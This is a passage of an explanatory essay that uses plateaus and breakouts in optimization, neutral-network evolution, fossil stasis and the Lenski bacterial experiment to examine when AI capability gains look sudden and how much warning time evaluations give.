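# Plateaus and breakouts in optimization as a model for sudden jumps in AI capability

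## What counts as a sudden jump in capability

Researchers disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems will gain new abilities gradually or in steps. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "crashing waves", where systems go quickly from failing at a narrow set of tasks to succeeding at them, from "rising tides", where they improve at many tasks at once. The researchers surveyed more than 6,000 work tasks and found mostly rising tides. Research on optimization is relevant because developers build modern AI systems by optimization, and many kinds of optimization processes barely improve for long stretches and then improve fast.

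### Optimization and training

Optimization is a search for the settings of a system that give the best score on some measure. An engineer who adjusts the shape of a wing to reduce drag is optimizing. Natural selection is a similar process that no one directs. Variants that reproduce faster leave more descendants, so the average fitness of the population tends to rise.

In AI the system is usually a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called its weight. The network gets its skills through training rather than by hand-coding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting the weights based on examples.

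To adjust the weights automatically, developers need a single number for how wrong the network's outputs are. This is the loss, and lower is better. The usual method of reducing it is gradient descent. A computer works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and then moves all the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

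Here w is the list of weights, L is the loss, ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the move. One such update is a training step. For example, a toy network might have one weight and a loss of (w − 3)². At w = 0 the loss is 9 and the slope is −6. With η = 0.1, one step moves the weight to 0.6 and lowers the loss to 5.76. The move is proportional to the slope, so training can stall where the loss is nearly flat because the weights hardly move.

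Large language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, a model reads an enormous amount of text and predicts each next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, which is about 1.39 when p is one quarter and 0.69 when p is one half. The pretraining loss is the average over all tokens. It covers everything from punctuation to mathematics, so a particular skill can change a lot without changing the average much.

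Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts a task, receives a reward if it does well, and training makes that kind of output more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as Bengio and colleagues explain, the reward depends on an objective check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. Developers track the average reward or the success rate, where higher is better.

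### Plateaus, breakouts, jumps and trend breaks

A plateau is a stretch of an optimization process in which the measured score hardly changes. A breakout is the rapid improvement that ends it. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, observed both while training small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on algorithmic tasks. During the plateaus, parts of the networks were slowly approaching a useful configuration. This is an example of hidden progress, which is change inside a system that brings the breakout closer but does not show in the measured score.

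A jump is a gain much larger than the earlier trend predicts for the same step in time, training or compute (the amount of calculation that goes into a system). Calling something a jump therefore requires a forecast to compare it with. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of historical technologies, measures the difference in years. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the machine came 95 years early.

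Whether an advance counts as a sudden jump can depend on the trend used to forecast it. If one expects linear or exponential growth, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876 shows eleven jumps, each equal to between ten and a hundred years of expected progress. AI Impacts also found a hyperbolic curve, which steepens towards a fixed date, and no ship was more than ten years ahead of that curve. The count also depends on how large a jump must be to qualify. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across the board) counts a gain in computer chess in 2007 as a discontinuity of a little over five years. The larger investigation set a minimum of ten years, and by that standard chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 contain no discontinuities.

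A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress, whereas a jump is a one-time change in its level. The difference matters a lot to forecasters because a trend break makes an old forecast increasingly wrong. If a score has been rising by 10 points a year, a single jump of 20 points puts it two years ahead of the old forecast, where it stays. If the rate instead doubles to 20 points a year, the score is one year ahead after one year and five years ahead after five.

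A one-off jump and a faster rate of progress can also occur together. In 1987 a new material raised the record temperature for superconductivity as much as 140 years of progress at the earlier rate would have, and the record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports the same combination in three of four measures of AI capability. On those three, models that reason in intermediate steps before answering showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as models that do not.

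### The score and the clock

Whether a graph of progress has a plateau or a jump depends on what is on each axis. The vertical axis is a score, and most scores in AI have no natural unit. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the example of FrontierMath, a test of 300 hard mathematics problems. A rise of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved problems. The model may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have gained a single skill that all 60 problems required. Someone has to look at the problems to find out which.

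Steady progress on one score can also be abrupt on another. In chess, the Elo rating system converts a rating advantage of d points into an expected result of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). If a program starts 800 points behind a fixed opponent and gains 200 points a year, its expected share of the points available rises from 1 percent to 3, 9, 24, 50, 76 and then 91 percent over six years. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the idea to an AI's chance of outwitting humanity. This is only an analogy, because no Elo rating exists for that ability, but the arithmetic is sound for any contest that follows the formula. A standard objection to reports of new abilities in larger models is that some scoring rules produce apparent jumps by themselves.

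How sudden a jump looks depends on the graph's horizontal axis, which can show at least four things: training steps, compute, calendar time or successive releases. A breakout that takes up 2 percent of a 90-day training run may look gradual on a graph of training steps with a fine enough scale, but it lasts less than two days in calendar time. Someone who sees only released models would see the whole change between one release and the next.

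Whether a gain in capability looks sudden can depend on whether time is measured in training steps or between releases. In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a model at 10,000 steps a month, and its score on a test rises by one percentage point every 1,000 steps. The developer releases a copy at the end of month 1 and another at the end of month 9. The score rises steadily during training, but the second copy scores 80 percentage points higher than the first.

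| End of month | Training steps | Score of the model in training | Score of the best released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 30,000 | 30% | 10% |
| 5 | 50,000 | 50% | 10% |
| 7 | 70,000 | 70% | 10% |
| 9 | 90,000 | 90% | 90% |

The developer sees scores rise in a straight line, while the public sees no change for eight months and then a gain of 80 points. To the public, this looks the same as a plateau followed by a breakout, and it passes the test for a jump because the trend in released models had been flat.

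The model in training could instead stay at 10 percent until month 5 and then climb to 90 percent in two days. The released models would still score 10 and 90 percent, so nobody outside could tell from those two releases whether the process was smooth or abrupt. Partly for this reason, Epoch AI prepares its data in several ways. One version carries the best available score forward day by day, like the last column of the table, and another draws a straight line between successive record-setting models. Epoch AI's broad conclusions held when the method changed, which is reassuring about the trend but cannot show what happened inside any one training run.

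Real releases show the same effect. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's main model generations by time horizon, which is how long humans need for tasks that a model completes half the time. GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. Both increases, though large, fit the long-term trend. OpenAI had also released other models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the Center for AI Safety's *OpenAI releases GPT-5* pointed out that GPT-5 was not a step change from the recent ones.

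Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, is harder to classify. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of them about exploiting known software flaws, and put the model seven months ahead of trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. An earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model from partway through its development, was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, relays an analysis by Ramez Naam in which Mythos broke the trend line of Anthropic's own models on a general index, but not the line for all companies together. Ryan Greenblatt disputed that the analysis was meaningful. A claim that Mythos was a jump should therefore specify at least the capability measured, the version of the model, and which companies' models it is compared with.

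### Three claims that often run together

People who speak of sudden AI progress may mean that a skill forms abruptly within one training run, that a new model is far ahead of the last one, or that people did not expect a capability. Each can be true without the others. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, similarly complained that writers had tended to treat the sudden emergence of AGI and an explosive growth in its abilities afterwards as one hypothesis.

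Abrupt learning within a training run has the most direct experimental support, because researchers can watch it happen. But it need not cause any difference between one model and the next. Gopalani and Hu also found symptoms of their plateaus, such as highly repetitive output, early in the pretraining of two real language models, Pythia and OLMo. If every model gets through that phase long before release, users never encounter a model from before the breakout.

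A large lead over the previous model does not require a breakout. In the table above, the lead came from a long gap between releases, and more compute or a better training method could also produce one. AI Impacts argues that some of the most discussed consequences of sudden progress, such as one party gaining a decisive strategic advantage, arguably require a large discontinuity, and an abrupt change somewhere in a training curve would not be enough.

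Surprise depends on the observer as well as the system. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) described two models of late 2025 as getting "incrementally better" until they crossed an invisible line and many harder coding problems suddenly opened up. This is one user's impression, but it clearly describes surprise without a jump. Professional forecasters have also been surprised by a break in a trend. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded to an estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI's own contribution. They called an AI-driven acceleration of this size "very unexpected" and brought their forecasts forward.

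Researchers define "emergent" capabilities differently. Bengio and colleagues define them as ones that arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict. Other researchers use the term for abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, whether or not anyone predicted them.

### Warning time

For safety, the practical measure is warning time, the time between the first usable sign that a capability is coming and its arrival. Warning time depends partly on the evaluation interval, which is the gap between two rounds of capability testing. Developers can measure this interval in calendar time, compute or loss.

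Suppose that in the invented example a score of 30 percent is the first usable sign of a dangerous skill, and a score of 70 percent means the model has it. Testing the model monthly during training gives four months' warning. Testing only released models gives none, because the score passes both levels between one test and the next. In the abrupt version of the example, even monthly tests are too infrequent, because the whole climb takes two days. Any earlier warning would have to come from something other than the score, such as a measurement of hidden progress inside the network.

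The shape of a curve is therefore not enough to judge by. Populations of organisms, small neural networks and frontier AI models all have records of slow and fast progress, and the same four questions apply to each: what changed during the plateau, what ended it, how abrupt the breakout was and by what measure of time, and whether an observer at the time could have foreseen it.

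## Populations evolving on neutral networks

In some simple models of evolving populations, average fitness stays level for many generations while the population's genes keep changing. Fitness then rises within a few generations and levels off again. These models make a good first case because they are simple enough that one can calculate how long a plateau should last.

### Genotype, phenotype and neutral mutation

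An organism's genotype is the information it inherits, its phenotype is its physical form and behaviour, and its fitness is its rate of reproduction. Selection favours some phenotypes over others, but mutations alter the genotype, and many of them do not change the phenotype. A mutation that leaves fitness unchanged is neutral.

RNA is a convenient example because a single molecule has both a genotype and a phenotype. As Fontana explains in *The Topology of the Possible*, the genotype is the molecule's sequence of letters (A, U, G and C), which enzymes can copy. A pairs with U, and G pairs with C or U, so a strand folds back on itself where two stretches can pair. The resulting pattern of pairs is the molecule's shape, or phenotype, and it affects what the molecule does chemically. Computers can predict this pattern quickly, though not the full three-dimensional structure.

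There are far more sequences than shapes. Aguirre, Buldú and colleagues (2011), in *Topological Structure of the Space of Phenotypes*, computed how all 16.8 million possible 12-letter sequences fold and found only 57 shapes. A neutral network is a set of sequences that have the same shape and are linked by single mutations. The 57 shapes corresponded to 645 neutral networks, so two sequences can share a shape without having a neutral path between them.

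Longer sequences have more room for neutral paths. A sequence of 100 letters has 300 neighbours one mutation away, since each letter can change to three others. Typically, a good share of the sequences within one or two mutations have the same shape as the original. According to a review by Aguirre, Catalán and colleagues (2018), *On the networked architecture of genotype spaces*, most shapes are rare and a few are very common. The network of a common shape extends so far that two of its members can differ almost as much as two random sequences.

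A neutral mutation can change the effects of later mutations. In one of Fontana's examples, changing a C to a G at one position leaves the shape unchanged but alters the shape that a later mutation elsewhere produces. A population can therefore gain access to new shapes without any visible change. Huynen, Stadler and Fontana (1996), in *Smoothness within ruggedness*, concluded that populations on these networks split into groups that wander independently. The groups can search vast areas of sequence space while the dominant shape stays the same, which makes success depend much less on where a population starts.

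### An evolution run, step by step

*The Evolutionary Unfolding of Complexity* (Crutchfield and van Nimwegen, 1999) describes a computer run that shows the whole process. The population consists of 250 strings of 30 bits, each divided into three blocks of ten. A string's fitness is the number of blocks that match a target setting. Of the roughly 1.07 billion possible strings, one has fitness 3, 3,069 have fitness 2 and about 3.14 million have fitness 1. In every generation the computer draws 250 parents with probability proportional to fitness and copies them, flipping each bit with a probability of 0.005.

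All 250 strings begin with fitness 0, so selection has no effect yet, but mutation and random sampling keep changing the population. Around generation 20, one string acquires a complete correct block. Its descendants soon take over, and average fitness rises until new mutations balance the advantage of the fitter strings.

The population then drifts among strings with one correct block. A string with two correct blocks appears around generation 60, and the population has settled at the new level by generation 70. The last correct block appears around generation 170, after the longest plateau, which lasts about 100 generations. Strings with that block take roughly another 30 generations to spread. The pattern resembles punctuated equilibrium in fossils, but the environment here never changes, so a plateau can end without an outside event.

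During a plateau, selection removes strings that lose a correct block but does not favor those closer to completing the next one. A string with nine of the next block's ten bits correct reproduces no faster than a string with two. Neutral drift therefore differs from gradient descent near a saddle point, where a slight slope still gives a direction of escape.

The exits are rare partly because fitter networks tend to be smaller. Fontana compares networks to countries. A random step out of Monaco usually leads into France, but one out of France hardly ever leads into Monaco. Some changes of RNA shape are also difficult because several base pairs have to move at once. For example, one strand may have to slide along another, which a single mutation can cause only in certain sequences.

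These difficult changes do not always show up as jumps in fitness. In *Continuity in Evolution*, Fontana and Schuster (1998) simulated RNA populations under selection and found that sudden progress coincided mostly, but not always, with such changes of shape. When Fontana reconstructed the ancestry of the winning molecules in one run, the first two jumps in fitness involved easy changes, and a crucial difficult change had no effect on fitness.

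### How long a plateau lasts

Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield (1998), in *Optimizing Epochal Evolutionary Search*, calculate the length of plateaus for a test problem called the Royal Staircase. A string has N blocks of K bits each. If it begins with I consecutive ones, its fitness is

f = 1 + ⌊I/K⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. Fitness therefore rises by one for each complete block of ones, counted from the left, and a correct block further along counts for nothing until all the blocks before it are correct. The population has M strings, and μ is the chance that any one bit flips during copying.

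Take blocks of ten bits. Each block has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings, of which one is correct. If all 1,023 wrong settings are equally likely, the chance that copying turns a wrong block into the correct one is

(1 − (1 − μ)¹⁰) / 1,023

With μ = 0.01, at least one of the ten bits flips in 9.6 percent of copies, so each copy has about a 1 in 10,700 chance of finding the first block. For a population of 150 strings, that is about a 1.4 percent chance per generation. About 80 percent of new types spread, and the others die out because they leave no offspring or lose the block through mutation. A plateau therefore has about a 1.1 percent chance of ending in each generation.

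Suppose this chance, q, is the same in every generation, and let T be the mean wait. One generation always passes, and with probability 1 − q the mean remaining wait is still T, so T = 1 + (1 − q)T. This gives T = 1/q, which is about 89 generations here.

The wait is also memoryless. The chance of t more generations without success is (1 − q)ᵗ, however many have already passed. If the population has waited 200 generations without success, the mean remaining wait is still 89, so a long plateau is no sign that a breakout is due. About 90 percent of waits last between 5 and 265 generations, so the average does not help much in predicting when a particular plateau will end.

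The same formulas give the mean wait for each block when a string has four of them:

| Blocks already correct | Share of population at the best fitness | Chance that a fitter type spreads | Mean wait in generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% | 89 |
| 1 | 81% | 51% | 173 |
| 2 | 61% | 34% | 349 |
| 3 | 42% | 23% | 742 |

Later plateaus last longer even though every block is equally hard to set. With more correct bits to preserve, fewer strings are at the best fitness in any generation. Going from fitness 4 to 5 is also a smaller relative advantage than going from 1 to 2, so the population loses new types more often. The four waits add up to about 1,350 generations, or 203,000 evaluated strings. In simulations with these settings, van Nimwegen and Crutchfield found an average of about 200,000. With eight blocks of eight bits, the average was 500,000, but single runs ranged from fewer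 than 100,000 to many more than a million.

The constant q depends on the assumption that all the wrong settings are equally likely at any moment. But a string with nine correct bits in a block is about 100 times as likely to produce the complete block as a string with a randomly chosen wrong setting. Someone who could read the strings and knew the target could therefore forecast better than someone who saw only the fitness. Someone who could read the strings but didn't know the target could not tell a near miss from any other string.

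How long a plateau looks also depends on whether time is measured in generations or in strings evaluated. In this calculation, doubling the population halves the number of generations needed to find the next block but doesn't change the number of strings evaluated. A population larger than the number of possible strings contains strings of every fitness from the start, so its average fitness rises smoothly, without plateaus. For four blocks of ten bits, that would take more than a trillion strings and would amount to trying every possible one.

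### Entropy barriers and fitness barriers

The delays on the Royal Staircase come from entropy barriers, which arise because exits from a neutral network are rare. A population can cross one without losing fitness. The older explanation for evolutionary plateaus is a fitness barrier, which forces a population to pass through less fit genotypes to reach fitter ones. Biologists often picture this as a valley between two peaks.

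Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield (1999), in *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics*, compare the two in a model with a single valley. The population begins at a genotype with fitness σ, surrounded by genotypes with fitness 1. The exit is w mutations away. The barrier's height is set by σ and its width is w. For a fitness barrier the mean wait scales roughly as

T ∝ (1 / (w! M μ)) × (ln σ / μ)^(w − 1)

The formula follows from how quickly families of mutants die out in the valley. Mutants constantly fall into it, but they compete with fitter relatives at the peak, so a family dies out after about 1/ln σ generations. In that time it undergoes on average μ/ln σ of the mutations it needs, usually much less than one, but it must collect w − 1 of them to reach the exit. The factor w! counts the orders in which the w mutations can occur.

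Width therefore matters much more than height. Suppose that μ is 0.001 and the peak is twice as fit as the valley. Widening the valley from two mutations to three makes the wait about 230 times as long. Raising the peak from twice to four times the valley's fitness only doubles the wait for a valley of width two and quadruples it for width three. A population will eventually cross even an infinitely deep valley, because all w mutations can happen in a single copy.

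The opposite is true of a particle crossing an energy barrier, where the wait grows exponentially with the barrier's height and hardly depends on its width. The particle is unlikely to make the climb. In a population, a single mutation can easily cause a large drop in fitness, but surviving at low fitness long enough to get across is unlikely.

A larger population crosses a fitness barrier sooner because a single lineage can make the crossing. The wait is roughly proportional to 1/M, where M is the population size. Some earlier models predicted a wait that grows exponentially with population size because they required the whole population to cross. Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield found this exponential relationship only in a narrow range of very shallow valleys. If a valley is shallower still, selection can no longer hold the population at the peak, and the fitness barrier becomes an entropy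 barrier. For a population of 250 ten-bit strings and a mutation rate of 0.005, this happens when the peak's fitness advantage is below about 6 percent.

To cross an entropy barrier, a population has to search most of the neutral network. If the network consists of all strings of L bits, a rough estimate of the wait is 2ᴸ/(MLμ) generations. In simulations, doubling the population cut the wait by a factor of about 1.7, less than the factor of 2 this estimate predicts. Members of a population are related and tend to cluster, so some of the additional strings repeat what others have tried. Parallel search is therefore somewhat less efficient than the Royal Staircase calculation implies. Doubling the mutation rate cut the wait by a factor of about 2.5, because it speeds up the search and spreads out the population.

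Neutral escape is still much faster than crossing a valley. Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield compared the two using ten blocks of five bits and a population of 500, with and without a ditch of lower fitness before each new level. The ditch was two mutations wide, the minimum for a fitness barrier in this model, but it made the plateaus 50 to 250 times as long. To get plateaus of similar length without ditches, they had to increase the blocks from five bits to twelve, giving each block 128 times as many settings.

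The gap is wider at the low mutation rates typical of organisms. Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield give an example with one mutation per million copied letters, a valley three mutations wide, a fitness disadvantage of 1 percent in the valley, and 60 neutral neighbours for each genotype. The population would explore on the order of a billion neutral genotypes before it crossed the valley. This is a rough estimate, but it supports their conclusion that a population on a plateau will most likely leave by a neutral path if there is one. Otherwise, it will probably cross the narrowest valley rather than the shallowest.

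### Drift towards better-connected regions

Populations tend to move towards the better-connected parts of a neutral network, where genotypes have more neighbours that are also on the network. These genotypes reproduce no faster than others on the network, but they lose fewer offspring to harmful mutations, so their descendants become more common. The population therefore becomes more robust to mutation.

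In *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen tested this on a network of 51,028 RNA sequences, each 18 letters long and therefore with 54 neighbours. On average, 12.0 of these were neutral. Their theory predicted that the average in a large population would settle at 15.7, and simulated populations reached this value whether they started in a well-connected or a poorly connected region. The effect requires many mutants, so it disappears when the population size times the mutation rate is far below one. It reached full strength when that product was about 500.

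This change is directional, but it barely shows in the fitness curve. If 1 percent of copies carry a mutation, moving from 12.0 to 15.7 neutral neighbours raises average fitness by less than a tenth of a percent. Measuring how many mutated offspring remain functional would make the change much easier to track.

Whether this directed change brings a breakout closer depends on where the exits from the network are. *Neutral quasispecies evolution and the maximal entropy random walk* examined a network of 17,557 RNA sequences in which narrow ridges connected the denser parts. At equilibrium, the share of the population at a given sequence varied by seven orders of magnitude between the core and the periphery. Such a population may take very long to find an exit on a sparsely occupied ridge. The claim by Huynen and colleagues that drift allows a search of vast areas therefore does not hold for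 every network. On networks like this one, the directed change makes the population more robust but does not necessarily bring the next improvement closer.

Greater robustness can also produce breakouts. In *Adaptive evolution on neutral networks*, Wilke simulated 10,000 strings whose fitness was always 0 or 1, so no string could be fitter than the viable ones already present. Average fitness still rose in sudden steps when the population found better-connected networks, because more offspring survived. A jump in the average score therefore does not prove that any individual has become better. The steps appeared when moving between networks took three simultaneous mutations, but when it took only two, the population went almost straight to the best-connected region.

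Some evidence from nature suggests that change during a plateau can precede a breakout. According to the 2018 review by Aguirre and colleagues, genetic diversity in influenza A expands before strains appear that escape people's existing immunity. Diversity might therefore be an early sign of a breakout, although it does not indicate which strain will succeed.

### Programs as genotypes

Fontana points out that a computer program's text corresponds to the genotype and its behavior to the phenotype, since a programmer can change what the program does only by editing the text. Many edits leave the behavior unchanged, so programs can form neutral networks too.

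In some recent AI systems, a language model proposes edits to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the better versions become the starting point for further edits. The Royal Staircase calculation does not carry over directly because the model's edits are not random. The model can make coordinated changes to several lines, which could take the search across a valley in one step. Its chance of success may also change between attempts if its input includes the results of earlier ones, in which case the wait is no longer memoryless.

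Researchers can test whether neutral drift contributed to a breakout by tracing the ancestry of the best program and reversing earlier edits that left the score unchanged. If the later improvement then fails, it depended on those neutral edits. If it still works, a single good proposal is the simpler explanation. A graph of the best score so far can't distinguish these cases, because the best score never falls, so any search that improves only occasionally will produce a staircase.

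## Stasis and bursts in fossils and in a bacterial experiment

Biologists can look for plateaus and breakouts in fossils and in laboratory populations of bacteria. Fossils cover millions of years, but they preserve body shape rather than fitness, and successive samples may be thousands of years apart. The bacterial records cover only decades, but researchers can freeze the bacteria, revive them and rerun their evolution.

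### The claim of 1972

Darwin expected one species to turn into another through a long series of small steps. Fossils rarely show such a series, which he attributed to gaps in the record. In *Punctuated Equilibria* (1972), the palaeontologists Eldredge and Gould argued that many of the abrupt changes seen in fossils are real. They held that a species changes little for most of its existence (stasis) and that most change happens quickly when a new species branches off.

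Eldredge and Gould took their mechanism from the biology of living species. A small population becomes isolated at the edge of its parent species' range, adapts to local conditions and stops interbreeding with the rest. If it later spreads back, its fossils appear suddenly in the parent species' range, often beside those of its unchanged ancestor. Someone digging at a single site there would find an abrupt break even if every layer had survived, because the change took place somewhere else. Similarly, the public sees an AI developer's releases but not the training between them.

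"Sudden" here means sudden on a geological timescale. Gould told the Academy of Achievement that the branching may take thousands of years, a tiny fraction of one percent of the stable period that follows. If a species forms in 5,000 years and then lasts 5 million, the burst takes up 0.1 percent of the time. For an animal with one generation a year, that is still 5,000 generations of ordinary selection. The theory therefore differs from the older "hopeful monster" idea, in which a single large mutation produces a new kind of organism.

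People now use the term "punctuated equilibrium" for almost any sudden change. In *The many ways toward punctuated evolution* (2024), Duran-Nebreda, Vidiella and colleagues, including Eldredge, suggest calling the general step-like pattern "punctuated evolution" and keeping the older term for the theory about fossils.

### Counting stasis in fossil sequences

For decades experts looked at the same fossils and reached opposite conclusions. Hunt, in *Evolutionary Patterns in Fossil Lineages*, replaced verbal descriptions with three statistical models. Each describes how the average of a trait, such as the width of a shell, changes from one sample to the next:

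- In a random walk, the trait moves by random steps that average zero.
- In directional change, the steps have an average other than zero.
- In stasis, the trait varies randomly around a fixed value.

Hunt then compared how well each model fitted, using the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2K − 2 ln L

L is the probability of the data under the model and K is the number of adjustable parameters. A lower value is better, so an extra parameter is justified only if it improves the fit enough to lower the value.

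In 2007 Hunt applied this method to 251 series of 6 to 114 samples each, from 53 lineages. Two larger compilations followed, by Hunt, Hopkins and Lidgard in 2015 and by Voje in 2016. They share some data, so they are not independent tests.

| Compilation | Series | Stasis | Directional change | Random walk or more complex pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt, 2007 | 251 | 46% | 5% | 49% |
| Hunt, Hopkins and Lidgard, 2015 | 709 | 38% | 9% | 53% |
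| Voje, 2016 | 450 | 34% | 12% | 54% |

Steady directional change is rare in all three, and probably even rarer in nature, because palaeontologists have tended to publish the interesting trends. Stasis alone also falls short of a majority, but the 2015 compilation included models that switch from one pattern to another, and 63 percent of its series were best fitted by stasis for at least part of their length.

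Lieberman and Strotz (2025), in *Punctuated equilibria from 2008 to 2023*, argue that these figures understate stasis. Eldredge and Gould required only that the oldest and youngest members of a species be statistically indistinguishable. A trait that changes and then returns to its starting value meets that definition even if a random walk fits it better. Lieberman and Strotz compare such a trait to a baseball runner who three times takes a 15-foot lead off first base and returns. The runner has covered 90 feet, the distance to second base, but is still at first.

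The point about net change is fair, but stasis and a random walk lead to different forecasts. The best guess for the distant future is the long-run average under stasis and the latest value under a random walk. The uncertainty stays the same under stasis but keeps growing under a random walk.

Bursts are also hard to identify statistically in any one lineage. In a well-known series of trilobites, the number of tail rings rose over about two million years, and palaeontologists disagreed about whether the rise was gradual or a pulse. In Hunt's analysis, a single burst received 50 percent of the statistical support, a random walk 38 percent and a steady trend 12 percent. Ergon (2026), in *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data*, adds that Hunt's method can overestimate or underestimate directional change when the measurements are few and noisy.

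### Gaps in the record and the missing mechanism

Darwin's explanation is still plausible for some jumps. *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions* (2024) simulates the build-up of sediment and finds that samples spaced evenly through the rock can be less than a thousand years apart in one place and more than half a million in another. A long gap in a steady trend would look like a jump. Gaps explain stasis much less well, because a steadily changing species should still look different on either side of the gap.

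One unusually complete fossil record shows in detail what a burst can look like. A lineage of stickleback fish invaded a lake where sediment formed a countable layer each year, and then lost much of its bony armour. Researchers collected about 5,000 fish, enough to follow the change in steps of 250 years. The armour shrank quickly at first and then more slowly, as expected for a population approaching a new optimum. A model of this process fit the data clearly better than random drift did. Selection was weak, with fitness differences of about 1 to 5 percent or less. Hunt notes that the same change would look like an instantaneous jump at the coarser resolution of most fossil records.

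The original mechanism has held up less well than the pattern. Eldredge and Gould drew on a theory that small, isolated populations escape genetic constraints that keep larger ones from changing. The biologist Jerry Coyne objects in *Punctuated equilibrium is dead; long live the Modern Synthesis* (Why Evolution Is True, 2021) that there is little evidence for this. Experimenters have repeatedly reduced populations to as few as two individuals and have never seen even the beginning of reproductive isolation.

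Defenders of the theory have mostly moved to other mechanisms. Futuyma proposed in 1987 that speciation preserves change rather than causing it. In his account, local populations adapt all the time, but interbreeding and local extinction soon erase the results. When a population becomes a separate species, it stops interbreeding with other populations, and its changes last long enough to enter the fossil record.

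It is still unclear whether most change coincides with branching. Hunt's 2013 study of a genus of deep-sea crustaceans had 51 populations from 14 lineages, which is good data by the field's standards. Even so, the share of body-size evolution that took place at branching could have been anywhere from almost none to almost all.

### Waiting near a saddle point

Another explanation of stasis needs neither an isolated population nor a changing environment. Suppose that a large population contains several types. Let xᵢ be the share of type i, fᵢ its fitness and f̄ the average fitness. Without mutation, the shares change according to

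dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

so types that are fitter than average spread and the rest decline. When one type makes up the whole population, nothing changes. If a fitter type is possible but absent, this resting state is a saddle point. A harmful mutation dies out and the population returns to where it was, but a beneficial mutation can carry it away.

The population spends most of its time waiting for that mutation. If k beneficial mutations are available, each arising with probability λ per individual per generation, one appears about every 1/(kλN) generations in a population of size N. A successful type with a fitness advantage s then takes over in about (2 ln N)/s generations.

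For example, suppose a population of 100,000 has one beneficial mutation available, with a mutation rate of one in a billion and an advantage of 10 percent. The mutation appears about every 10,000 generations, but only about one in eleven new mutants avoids dying out by chance. A successful mutant therefore takes about 110,000 generations to appear, on average, and about 230 more to take over. The dominant type is stable 99.8 percent of the time.

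This assumes a large population in which beneficial mutations are so rare that one usually finishes spreading before the next appears. It also assumes that harmful mutations are too uncommon to alter the population's make-up much, and that each type's fitness stays fixed. When beneficial mutations are common, several spread at once and compete, and the long waits disappear.

The population in this model has no fitness slope to follow until the right mutation occurs. In this respect, it resembles a population drifting on a neutral network more than a neural network near a saddle point in training.

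The result shows that long waits and quick takeovers are normal under these conditions, but it does not fully explain fossil stasis. It concerns single mutations, and if each takeover lengthened a bone by 1 percent, the genes would change in steps while the fossils showed a gradual trend. Living populations also often have enough genetic variation to evolve quickly, so a shortage of mutations is unlikely to hold every trait still for a million years. The environment may matter more. When Hunt, Hopkins and Lidgard simulated traits that simply tracked a long-term temperature curve, they got shares of stasis, random walks and trends very similar to those in real fossils.

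### Twelve flasks of bacteria

On 24 February 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single genotype. Every day since, someone in the laboratory has moved 1 percent of each culture into fresh medium (Fox and Lenski, 2015, *From Here to Eternity*). The bacteria then grow back a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 doublings, or generations. The laboratory freezes a sample of each population every 500 generations.

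The medium contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and about twelve times as many molecules of citrate. According to *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment is contingent* (2018), the recipe dates from 1950, when citrate was used to make penicillin more lethal in a different kind of experiment, and later laboratories never changed it. *E. coli* normally cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present, because its gene for the protein that brings citrate into the cell is switched off.

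For more than 30,000 generations, no population used citrate. By generation 31,500, one of the twelve contained a few cells that could grow on it, though poorly. The flask became visibly cloudier only at about generation 33,100, after better citrate users had evolved and the population had grown several times larger. None of the other eleven has ever evolved this ability, and Minnich and Hovde (2025) note in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* that no further case has appeared in another 20 years.

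### Replaying the experiment

The long delay had two possible explanations. The trait might have required one extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, which would make the wait memoryless, like the waits on the Royal Staircase. Or earlier mutations might have made the trait easier to reach without visibly improving the population's use of citrate.

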